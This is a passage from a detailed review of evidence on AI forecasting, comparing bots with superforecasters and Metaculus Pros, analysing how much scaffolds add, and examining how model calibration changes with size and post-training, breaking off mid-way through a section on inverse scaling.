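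Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. It argues that the strongest evidence, from randomised trials, shows that teams do better than individuals. ForecastBench uses the median of all the superforecasters' forecasts, which captures the benefit of averaging but not of discussion. A reader of the October 2025 post by Bastani and colleagues objected that the comparison is unfair to the models, because it sets one model's forecast against the median of a crowd. This objection applies less to Cassi's system, which itself combines several models' forecasts.

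The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Harford wrote in October that the Institute was still gathering human forecasts, and it had published no results by early December. In mid-November, after speaking to people at the Institute, Alexander (2026) still relied on the July result in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Good Judgment argues that the results of another one-off contest would also go out of date, and would prefer a continuing contest in which people can update their forecasts.

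Good Judgment's remaining objection to the human comparison is that ForecastBench uses the wrong questions. It quotes two of the Institute's examples of market questions: whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Forecasters can largely answer both from sports and climate records, so Cassi's lead on market questions is weaker evidence of skill at predicting one-off events than it first appears.

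Governments also often need conditional forecasts, such as how much bread prices would fall if the ministry cut a tariff. According to Alexander, the Institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year before and found they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI still trailed the best superforecasters on such questions, but they had no current measurement.

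### Whether anyone beats the market price

Both the AI systems and the superforecasters on ForecastBench saw the market price and could score well by repeating it. One superforecaster wrote of a question that the current price of 36% seemed about right.

Dominus compared 527 entries with the market price on the day forecasts were due, resampling each entry's questions 2,000 times to see how much luck could affect the result. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 entries did reliably worse than the price and none did reliably better. That price was slightly harder to beat than the one in the prompt, which was ten days older and about 0.008 Brier points less accurate. Some of the 442 may have just copied the older price. On the published leaderboard, about a quarter of entries scored better than copying it would have.

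Two entries came close to beating the market reliably. Cassi's error was 0.022 Brier points lower than the market's (p = 0.004 before correction), and the superforecasters' was 0.017 lower (p = 0.017). Dominus calculates that, among the entries not clearly worse than the market, about two would look this good by luck alone.

Dominus nevertheless treats both results as meaningful, because other people had singled out Cassi and the superforecasters before the test. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, since the Institute chose them as the human benchmark before anyone knew the outcomes. It is less convincing for Cassi, because the Institute had singled out Cassi's system for scoring so well on market questions, and many of those questions counted again in August.

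The best AI systems have at least improved relative to the market. In April 2026, superforecasters scored 80.3 on market questions and the nearest AI entry scored 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*. Dominus calculated that matching the market price on the due date would then have scored 76.3, slightly more than the best AI. By August, matching the price would have scored only 72.3, because the pool of questions had become harder. Cassi scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6.

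*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) gives a more sceptical view. It estimates how much a model's forecast adds for someone who already knows the market price, using 25 rounds of ForecastBench from 2024 to 2026. Leading models added close to nothing, and the amount did not rise with scale. Superforecasters added at least ten times as much, though that figure comes from the July 2024 round. If this is right, the steady improvement in leading models' Brier scores reflects better knowledge of information already reflected in the market price. The result is about leading models in general, so a specialised system such as Cassi's could be an exception.

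A test by the *Financial Times* supports the same conclusion. Good Judgment reports that the newspaper compared an AI system's forecasts of US interest-rate decisions since November 2024 with market prices. The system only matched the market, and its written reasoning showed that it relied heavily on market data. Unlike the tournaments, this was a backtest, a test on events that had already happened.

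Good Judgment contrasts this with its own superforecasters, who gave a September 2025 rate cut a 100% chance while the market was in the low 90s. The example is weak evidence because moving from 92% to 100% on an event that happens improves the Brier score by only 0.006, and a few such forecasts can't show that the extra confidence was justified.

Good Judgment's later figures, in *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), are a fairer test. On the day before the election, its superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.086 across 16 races, compared with 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket. These scores assumed a Democratic win in Alaska, where the count was unfinished, but a Republican win there would have widened the gap. The races were not independent, however, so one correct view of the national mood could explain much of the superforecasters' lead. They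 were more confident than the market about the Democrats in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, and all three won.

Beating the market is a demanding standard because a market price already combines many people's judgement. It also doesn't quite fit the ministry, which needs a system that forecasts well without a prediction market because most questions about a country's food prices don't have one.

### Metaculus's Pros against the best bots

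Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments avoid several of ForecastBench's problems. In most seasons since 2024, Metaculus has recruited ten Pro forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, to answer some of the same questions as the bots at the same time, so the human scores are never out of date. Pros can see one another's forecasts and discuss them, which addresses Good Judgment's objection about people working alone. Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots so the bots can't copy them.

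In spring 2026, the Pros and the bots both forecast 99 scored questions, according to Metaculus. The Pros had three days for each question and the bots had the last hour and a half of that period, so the bots' news was at least as recent. Metaculus chose the ten bots on the bot team by their results on 198 other questions. Choosing the winners on the shared questions would have given the team credit for luck. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

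Metaculus scores the bot team against the Pros with the same logarithmic formula it uses to compare two bots. A negative score means the Pros did better. If the Pros gave 70% to an event that happened, the bots would score −20 for a forecast of about 57% and −1.25 for a forecast of about 69%.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
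| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

The summer interval is estimated from the p-value that Wilson reports, 0.935 for the hypothesis that the teams were equally good. The estimated difference between the teams is closer to zero in summer than in spring, but it is less precise, so either team could have been several points better.

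For four seasons the bots stayed well behind the Metaculus Pros, and the intervals were wide enough that the bots' true score might have been about −15 throughout. The gap then almost closed between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026. The change of nearly 19 points is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Good Judgment said in July that the Pros led "by a large margin", which was true of the results then available. Metaculus did not publish its spring analysis until September.

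In spring, the Pros still outscored the bot team on 64% of questions, which would happen only about 1% of the time if each team were equally likely to win each question. But this could just mean that the Pros were more confident. If several events each had a 90% chance of happening, and the Pros forecast 95% while the bots forecast 90%, the Pros would typically win nine questions in ten by 5 points each and lose the tenth by 69. They would win far more often but have a lower average score.

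Individual Pros also did better than individual bots. In spring, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot on the shared questions. Wilson found that in summer, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten. These rankings use total points, which penalises bots that leave questions unanswered. One spring bot, Preseen-Chestnut, answered only 71 of the 99 questions and finished 15th, although its average score was higher than six of the Pros' averages.

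The best spring bot scored −4.5 against the Pro team alone, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Combining bots thus closed much of the gap, possibly because the bots worked separately and made different mistakes, while the Pros had already conferred. Adding weaker bots did not help. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08, so the near tie with the Pros applies only to bots with strong results on other questions.

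In spring the bot team was behind on yes-or-no questions (−2.5) and multiple-choice questions (−5.0) but ahead on numerical ones (3.5). The numerical result is relevant to a ministry interested in prices, but it comes from fewer than 30 questions, and Metaculus advises against giving it much weight.

The Pros are not a purely human benchmark either. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says that top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. A tie with them may therefore mean that experts who use AI no longer have a measurable advantage over the best automated systems.

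### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is an open seasonal contest in which people and AI systems answer about fifty forecasting questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that in spring 2026, people came first and second and an AI system from the company Preseen came third. An AI won for the first time in the summer season, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

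On 20 August, while the summer Cup was still running, a bot named laertes led with 661 points, ahead of two people with 621 and 588. AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, had thought a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best forecasters, but now considers the two close. However, de Neufville sees the Cup as more like an exhibition match than a strict test.

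With only about fifty questions and many entrants, the winner needs luck as well as skill. Several bots finishing near the top is better evidence of skill than one bot finishing first, because the same lucky guess is less likely to explain all their results. The result is also consistent with the Pro comparison, in which laertes was on the spring bot team. It does little to show whether the best AI systems are slightly better or slightly worse than the best people.

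### How much the scaffold adds

Metaculus's simple in-house bots offer a rough way to separate the effect of a bot's scaffold from that of its model. If another bot beats them with a similar model, its scaffold is probably the reason. An in-house bot running OpenAI's o1 won the tournament in the first quarter of 2025. The best in-house bot came 2nd of 96 in the next quarter, 14th of 134 in fall 2025 and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. Metaculus concludes that models have become much better at using scaffolds.

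The early wins partly reflected the choice of model. Writing for Metaculus about the first quarter of 2025, Wilson and Bash concluded that the base model mattered most and that scaffolds helped only slightly. But they noted that most entrants had avoided o1 because it was expensive. Metaculus's bot had a simple scaffold and a better model than its rivals, so we can't tell from its win how much a good scaffold would have added to o1.

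Later, the difference in models may have favoured the outside developers. Metaculus kept its in-house bots unchanged throughout the spring season, while outside developers could switch to newer models as they came out. The best in-house bot ran GPT-5.1. The ten best outside bots whose developers answered a survey all used GPT-5.2 or later, and nine of them used GPT-5.4. Some of the apparent effect of scaffolds is therefore probably due to newer models.

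The ranks also exaggerate the decline because the field grew. Second of 96 is in about the top 2%, while 14th of 134 and 18th of 173 are both in about the top 10%. Measured by percentile, the simple bots fell between spring and fall 2025 and have held steady since.

In spring, only 17 of the 111 outside bots finished above the best in-house bot, which used a single prompt of about thirty lines on a leading model. Many of the outside bots had more elaborate scaffolds, though some used weaker models or missed questions, which lowers a bot's total.

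Metaculus estimates that good scaffolding is worth nine months of model progress, based only on bots that succeeded. The five best bots in fall 2025 led by 5 to 11 points, which at 0.9 points a month equals about 6 to 12 months, and nine is the middle of that range. Some of the lead was probably luck, because winners tend to have been lucky as well as good. In the spring season, luck could typically move a top bot's average by about 2 points in either direction. If 100 equally good bots entered a tournament with that much luck, the five luckiest would finish about 4 points above the average.

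Subtracting those 4 points would leave a lead of 1 to 7 points, or between one and eight months. That overcorrects, because the winning bots succeeded partly through skill. The winning scaffolds' true lead is probably somewhere between the two ranges. Metaculus could remove the bias by choosing the best bots on half of the questions and measuring their lead on the other half, much as it already does for the Pro comparison.

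Alexander estimates that plain models are about six months behind specialised forecasting systems, which is within both ranges, but gives no calculation. Harford's figures also show a large gap on ForecastBench, with ordinary models scoring about 61 and the best specialised systems 68.8. Scaffolds may explain little of this gap. If Harford's figure for ordinary models comes from the leaderboard that withholds market prices, access to those prices alone could explain it. Dominus found that market prices add about 16 index points on market questions, which comes to about 8 points on the overall score.

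The bot team also gained nearly 19 points against the Pros between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026. At 0.9 points a month, simple bots would have gained about 8 points over those roughly nine months. As a rough estimate, if the Pros stayed equally good, better models would account for a little under half of the bot team's improvement, and better scaffolds could account for much of the rest.

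That calculation depends on the starting point. The bot team's average over its first four seasons was −14.5, and its score of −20 in the second quarter of 2025 may have been low by chance. Starting from the average, the gain is about 13 points, and model progress would explain more than half of it. With either starting point, better models and better scaffolds both plausibly contributed several points.

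### What the bot-makers reported

Metaculus also surveys developers after each season and compares their answers with their bots' scores. In fall 2025, 39 developers replied. The number of search services a bot used had a correlation of 0.42 with its total score, accounting for about 18% of the variation. Among prize winners, limiting how extreme a bot's probabilities could be had a correlation of 0.48 with the score. The time a developer had spent on a bot had almost no correlation with its score (0.08).

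These correlations can't show that adding a second search service improves a bot, because developers who pay for several services may also test their software more carefully, fix more bugs or run more expensive models. Capping improves a bot's score when a confident forecast turns out wrong, so its apparent value also depends on how many surprises there were in a season.

Metaculus analysed 48 replies from spring 2026. The strongest correlation, 0.42, was with using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast. The correlation was 0.26 for using any GPT-5 model, 0.20 for using at least one leading model and roughly zero for using one of Anthropic's Opus models. Of the 33 features that Metaculus tested, four had p-values below 0.05. Chance alone would produce one or two, and none of the four remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

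The strongest correlations involved research in one season and the choice of model in the next, and we can't tell from either survey which matters more. Developers' advice is also inconsistent. Some warned that newer models are not always better forecasters, and several recommended simple designs over complex ones.

The surveys also over-represent successful developers, because Metaculus requires only prize winners to reply. In the fall survey, 29 of the 39 developers had won prizes. The surveys are therefore a poor guide to how often a scaffold fails, which the ministry would need to know before paying for one.

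## Confidence and accuracy across model sizes and training stages

A forecasting score depends on both how much a model knows and how well it judges its own certainty (its calibration), so the gains on the leaderboards could come from either. To study calibration separately, researchers mostly use questions with known answers, on subjects such as science, trivia and mathematics. Larger models answer more of these questions correctly. Whether they are also better calibrated depends on how researchers measure confidence and how developers train the models after they have learned to predict text.

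### Four quantities called calibration

Studies use the word "calibration" for four different quantities. Suppose a researcher wants to know how sure a model is about the capital of Australia.

| Quantity | What the researcher does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token probability | Reads off the probability the model gives to its next token (a word or part of a word) | The model gives 75% to option B, Canberra |
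| Agreement among repeated answers | Asks the same question many times and groups the answers by meaning | 30 of 50 answers are Canberra, so confidence is 60% |
| Stated confidence | Asks the model how sure it is | The model writes "95%" |
| Entropy over long text | Compares how unpredictable the model finds its own writing and human writing | The model's history of Canberra becomes more erratic as it goes on |

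Calibration error can vary widely with how confidence is measured. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) gave a Qwen reasoning model 1,500 difficult factual questions and measured its confidence in three ways. They used a variant of ECE that takes the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. The error was 0.778 for stated confidence, 0.700 for the probability the model gave to the word "true" when asked to check its answer, and 0.251 for agreement among 16 answers.

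Agreement also separated right answers from wrong ones much better than stated confidence did. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Agreement scored 0.825 and stated confidence 0.559. The model's varying answers therefore contained information about its uncertainty that its stated confidence lacked. To get that information, a user has to generate 16 answers instead of one.

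### Next-token probabilities

Developers first train every language model to predict the next token in a huge body of text, which produces a base model. This training grades the predictions with the log score, a proper scoring rule, so it rewards calibration in predicting text, though not in predicting events.

In a multiple-choice test the answer is a single letter, so the probability the model gives that letter is its confidence. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that models were well calibrated on such tests, and that larger models were better calibrated. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still cites it as evidence that models can assess what they know.

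Larger models aren't always better calibrated, however. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026) reports a test in which models predicted people's next "like" in data from Luxembourg. Accuracy rose from 49.1% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 53.6% for one with 8 billion, but ECE worsened from 0.165 to 0.200. Further training on the task narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy. A comparison of two model sizes on one unusual task is weak evidence against the earlier trend, but it shows that the trend doesn't always hold.

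### Agreement among repeated answers

Next-token probabilities are less useful for open-ended answers, because "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" mean the same thing but start with different tokens. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore asked a model each question 50 times, grouped the answers by meaning, and used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 tests on trivia, hard factual questions and two sets of maths problems, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

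Base models that answered directly were nearly all well calibrated, including those with less than a billion parameters. Nakkiran and colleagues used accuracy as a stand-in for capability and found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error. The small models were already well calibrated, so there was little room for larger models to improve.

Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation extends the argument about the log score. Suppose a base model gives its most common answer 70% of the time on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. Making every version of that answer slightly less likely would reduce the model's training penalty. Training should remove such easy gains, as long as the model can predict from the question alone how likely it is to give each answer. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such gain remains. They conjecture that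 training does remove these gains, and their experiments support this.

The explanation also implies that calibration should fail when a model reasons step by step through a hard problem, because the model can't tell at the start what it will conclude. Base models that reasoned through maths problems were indeed underconfident. On school-level problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but many of the 50 attempts gave a different answer. The leading models on FutureEval also reason before they forecast, so the good calibration of base models may not carry over to them.

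### Entropy over long text

Entropy measures how unpredictable text is to a model as it writes. A model is calibrated in this sense if its own writing is, on average, as unpredictable to it as human writing. Base models usually become less calibrated as they write, because one odd word leads to more.

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, measured this error in base models with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters and fitted a power law:

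Calibration error ∝ (model size)ᵇ

The closer the exponent b is to zero, the less increasing model size reduces error. If b is −0.10, a model ten times larger has an error only about a fifth smaller. Halving the error requires a model about 1,000 times larger, and cutting it to a tenth requires one 10 billion times larger, with training data growing in proportion.

The figure of −0.10 is a theoretical prediction for one collection of short stories. On stories and Wikipedia articles, Cao and colleagues measured exponents of about −0.05 overall, with roughly zero for older model families and −0.13 for newer ones. Even at −0.13, a model would have to be about 200 times larger to halve the error. For code, the exponent was about −0.3, so a model ten times larger would have half the error.

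In the theory, the difference comes from rare words. If the frequency of the r-th most common word is proportional to 1/rᵅ, the chance of producing a word that appeared only once in training is proportional to m^(1/α − 1), where m is the amount of training data. In ordinary text α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero and more data barely lowers the chance, because it keeps bringing in new rare words. In code α is about 1.5, so the exponent is about −0.33 and the chance falls faster as data grows.

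Of the four quantities, this one is the least relevant to forecasting. A forecast is a single number, so drift over a thousand words hardly affects it. Drift could affect a system that writes many long scenarios and counts how often each outcome occurs.

### Stated confidence

Stated confidence is what a ministry would see when it asks a model for a forecast. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, asked eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. One test, ARC-Challenge, consists of school science questions. The other, TruthfulQA, has questions where a popular misconception points to a wrong answer. These are the results for the Qwen2.5 models:

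| Parameters | Science: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Misconceptions: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.522 | 22.4% | 0.631 | 0.477 |
| 1.5 billion | 66.5% | 0.210 | 0.492 | 42.9% | 0.412 | 0.495 |
| 3 billion | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.554 | 59.0% | 0.389 | 0.537 |
| 7 billion | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.579 | 69.2% | 0.211 | 0.581 |
| 14 billion | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.655 | 78.5% | 0.129 | 0.629 |

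Expected calibration error (ECE) fell steeply with model size because accuracy rose towards the models' stated confidence, which hardly changed. The median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on both tests. The fall in ECE therefore doesn't show that larger models had more self-knowledge.

Suppose a model's stated confidence is always 90%. If half of its answers are right, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy is 40 points. If its successor has the same fixed confidence but gets 85% right, the gap is only 5 points, even though the successor's confidence still doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. If the successor then gets only half right on a harder set of questions, the gap is 40 points again. Something similar happened with the largest Qwen model, whose ECE was more than five times higher on the misconceptions than on the science questions.

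This does not affect AUROC, which depends only on whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. On the science questions, AUROC rose from 0.52 for the smallest Qwen model to 0.66 for the largest, so self-knowledge did improve with size, but much less than the fall in ECE suggests. Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters got 89% of the science questions right with an AUROC of 0.509, so its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

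Shen also worked out whether a user could accept a model's more confident answers and check only the rest, if at most 20% of the accepted answers could be wrong. Only three of the 22 combinations of model and test met that limit with statistical confidence, and all three involved the two largest Qwen models.

The pattern is probably not limited to small models. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026) cites earlier work across several model families in which most of the improvement with size came from accuracy, while overconfidence persisted at every size. High accuracy also limits how overconfident a model can be, since a model that gets 95% of its answers right can't be overconfident by more than 5 percentage points on average. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) reports that reasoning models gave most answers a confidence of 90% to 100%, and that their high accuracy on easier tests hid their overconfidence.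 Calibration will therefore seem to improve on any test that models are close to mastering.

Leading commercial models do vary their confidence more. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 of them on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. A quarter of the questions were practically unknowable, such as what colour a particular kiosk in Madrid was on a particular day. Within each generation, the larger model had a better (lower) Brier score than the smaller one. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model from the same generation as Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.367. Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence would have scored 0.188.

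ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but it also rewards accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.7% of the questions right. If it had stated 82.7% confidence every time, it would have scored 0.143, so varying its confidence removed about 28% of its error. A human volunteer with internet access got 70.5% right and scored 0.105. Constant confidence would have given the volunteer 0.208, so varying it removed about half. The two scores are almost equal, but the volunteer was much better at recognising which answers were doubtful. This is only one person, so the comparison is a rough one.

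*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) examined which measures of AI safety merely track general capability. Brier scores tracked it closely, while a measure of calibration error alone tracked it only weakly. A developer who reports a better Brier score as better calibration may therefore have made the model more knowledgeable without improving its calibration.

Reasoning seems to help models' stated confidence track their actual chance of being right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.94 between the two for five reasoning models, compared with 0.48 for the other models. Even so, confidence changed too little with difficulty. On a version of one task that allowed a 20-year margin, models stated 80.5% confidence when their actual chance of being right was 92.0%.

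*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) found that a model's estimate of how hard a question is predicts another model's performance about as well as its own. Models may have learned which questions are hard for everyone rather than anything about their own abilities. This makes their estimates less useful for deciding when to switch to a different model. It matters less in forecasting, where much of the uncertainty comes from the event and is the same for every forecaster.

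### What post-training changes

Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, often damages the base model's calibration. *Agentic Large Language Models* recounts an early example from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, in which training on human feedback made the model's answer probabilities less well calibrated, possibly because the software that scored its answers favoured confident ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also point out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so developers who tune a model to do well on them teach it to guess.

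Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B, which kept size and most of the model's knowledge the same. The first was the base model, the second added training to imitate example answers, and the third added further training on raters' preferences between answers. The first two were fairly well calibrated, and the third was significantly worse. This fits their explanation, because imitation training still uses the log score and preference training does not. Mistral 7B is a single small model, but many of the other post-trained models they tested were also miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence.

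Post-training has a similar effect on long text. Cao and colleagues found that it corrects the drift of base models by making their writing more predictable, but overcorrects in the largest models. It also makes the models worse at predicting human text.

Another common method, on-policy distillation, can teach overconfidence directly. The developer gives a copy of the model extra help, such as a worked solution, and trains the original model, which doesn't get that help, to imitate the copy. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue that the model picks up the copy's certainty without the evidence behind it. With one version of the method, Qwen3-8B's average confidence on science questions rose from 90% to 97%, and its accuracy from 31% to 49%.

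Zhang and colleagues call this a "scaling law of miscalibration". But in their own figures, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 59 points to 48, and to 13 with another version of the method. The model became more confident, but its accuracy rose faster. Shen found the same effect across model sizes.

Some post-training also improves self-knowledge. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning on maths problems raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 44% to 72% and cut the ECE of its stated confidence from 0.474 to 0.174. Higher accuracy alone could explain nearly all of the fall in ECE, but AUROC also rose from 0.64 to 0.82, so the model got better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. A reward that also scores the stated confidence cut ECE much further in the smallest model, from 0.391 to 0.145, but barely changed it in Qwen3-8B.

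These results concern different quantities, so they conflict less than they seem to. Preference training harmed token probabilities and agreement among answers, which were initially good, while reinforcement learning on maths improved stated confidence, which was initially very poor. A ministry that can see only a model's stated probabilities never benefited from the base model's calibration, so it has less to lose from post-training than the GPT-4 result suggests.

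### Recent leading models

Some models released in 2026 state their confidence fairly accurately on some tasks. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) compares 19 general-purpose models on labelling texts. The median expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.066 for Claude Opus 5, 0.073 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.075 for Claude Sonnet 5. It was above 0.157 for each of the other 16 models.

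A model's calibration can vary greatly between tasks. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a test of question answering by AI agents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost every answer a confidence of at least 90%. Its confidence in those answers averaged about 98%, but only about 82% of them were right. On the same test, Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated, though mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried among other material. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy.

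The portrait test also showed progress between the models tested in June and the leading models of July. Most of the June models were overconfident, one by 29 points. The best June model was 7.8 points more confident when it was right than when it was wrong, and this difference reached 12.4 points among the July models. Higher accuracy at constant confidence could not have produced that increase.

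On harder or less familiar material, strong models can still be badly overconfident. *MSQA* (2026), a test of facts from many cultures, reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.391 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model overall. Most models were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they claimed more than 90% confidence. But low accuracy does not always mean poor calibration. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 got only 41% of its answers right but had an ECE of 0.13, so it must have expressed low confidence in many of them.

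*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) tests something closer to the judgement a ministry needs by asking models to sort research ideas into four classes. GPT-5.5 got 32.4% right, not far above chance, and had an ECE of 0.626. GPT-5.2 had an ECE of 0.701 in a slightly different test, and more than half of the difference could be due to GPT-5.5's higher accuracy. After training on examples of the task, the much smaller GPT-4.1 nano had an average ECE of 0.092. On this task, a modest amount of targeted training improved calibration far more than moving from one leading model to the next.

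### Confidence about future events

Forecasting tests whether a model can judge how likely an event is, rather than whether it knows a fact. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduced KalshiBench to test calibration on forecasts. Five models answered 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi that closed after the models' training data ended. All five had accuracy between 64% and 69%, but their reported ECE ranged from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning. Nel concludes that extra reasoning makes calibration worse.

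Much of that range probably comes from a misunderstanding about what the numbers meant. Each model had to give a yes-or-no answer and then its confidence that the answer was "yes", so a model that was almost sure of "no" should have written a number near zero. GPT-5.2 wrote at least 50% on 299 of the 300 questions. If it had answered "yes" that often, it would have been right about 40% of the time, because only 40% of the events happened. Its answers were right 65% of the time, so it must often have answered "no" and then stated its confidence in "no", which the scoring counted as confidence in "yes".

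Nel also reports each model's average confidence in its answers, and comparing this with accuracy largely avoids the problem.

| Model | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap in points | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 4.5 | 0.120 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 9.4 | 0.284 |
| Kimi K2 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 12.3 | 0.298 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 14.8 | 0.395 |
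| Qwen3-235B | 81.7% | 65.7% | 16.0 | 0.297 |

All five models still look overconfident, though Claude's gap could be due to chance with a sample of 300 questions. When GPT-5.2 was more than 90% confident, it was wrong 28% of the time. Nel also found that only Claude had a better Brier score than a constant forecast of 40%, but those scores use the same misread numbers, so the result is unreliable for at least some of the other models.

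The evidence doesn't support the conclusion about reasoning either. GPT-5.2's gap is no longer the largest, and the comparison is between models from different developers, not between one model at two levels of effort. ConfidenceBench compared GPT-5 at different levels of effort on questions with known answers. GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at standard effort and was 0.121 at high effort.

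## Forecasting tasks on which stronger models do worse

More capable models are better on average at forecasting yes-or-no events, but they do worse on some forecasting tasks. The best-documented cases involve quantities whose growth accelerates and then stops, such as infections early in an epidemic. More capable models tend to project the growth further, so they overshoot by more when it ends. How serious this is depends on how the forecasts are scored, because a few very large errors can largely determine an average.

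### Early examples of inverse scaling

Inverse scaling is when performance gets worse as models become more capable. In 2022, a group of researchers set up the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks that show it. Entrants submitted a set of text-completion questions, an argument that the task mattered, and plots of how GPT-3 models of different sizes performed on the questions. According to *Inverse Scaling* (2023), the prizes ranged from $5,000 to $100,000.

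*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that on six of eleven prize tasks, performance fell as models grew, then recovered in larger models. With one worked example in the prompt, the performance curves for all the tasks became U-shaped or flat. An inverse trend among today's models may therefore not continue in the next generation.

### Forecasts in a simulated world

In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) describe forecasting tasks on which performance fell as models became more capable and had not recovered among the strongest models they tested. They compared 29 models from seven developers, from GPT-3.5 Turbo (ECI 114) to Claude Opus 4.6 (ECI 155).

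Each question had a numerical answer, and each model gave the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of its forecast. A 90th percentile of 500 means a 90% chance that the result will be 500 or less. The researchers averaged each model's CRPS to measure its accuracy, then calculated the rank correlation between accuracy and ECI. The correlation is +1 if the more capable of any two models is always more accurate, and −1 if it is always less accurate.

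The first test, described in *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), used Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations found cities, collect taxes and fight. Software plays a game to turn 60 and writes a report of several hundred lines on the game so far. The model then forecasts quantities such as a civilisation's treasury at seven later points, from turn 90 to turn 270. The software continues the game afterwards to get the answers, so no model can have seen them in its training data.

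The correlation between ECI and accuracy was +0.67 for turn 90 but −0.42 for turn 270, with a 95% interval of −0.72 to −0.02 for the latter. Misreading the reports does not explain this, because nine of the models made almost no mistakes when Lee and colleagues asked them about turn 60 itself.

The reversal came from four quantities that can collapse. Treasuries fell more than 40% from their peak in 91% of the games, and territory, population and the number of cities declined in 35% to 48%. More capable models did worse on all four at turn 270, but better on the number of technologies, which can't fall, and on the overall score, which rarely falls for long. Only the treasury result was statistically significant by itself. The correlation for the other three together was −0.26, which could be due to chance (p = 0.18).

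### How better extrapolation can produce larger errors

Suppose weekly cases of a disease go from 20 to 40 to 80. A weak model might extrapolate only the latest increase of 40 and predict 480 cases ten weeks later. A stronger model detects the doubling and predicts about 82,000. If weekly cases level off at 500, the weak model's forecast is off by 20 and the stronger model's by more than 80,000. If cases had risen steadily from 40 to 80 to 120, both models would have made similar forecasts, and neither could have missed by so much.

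Merrill and colleagues found this pattern mainly in the upper part of the forecasts. CRPS combines a separate penalty for each percentile, called pinball loss. For the 90th percentile it is:

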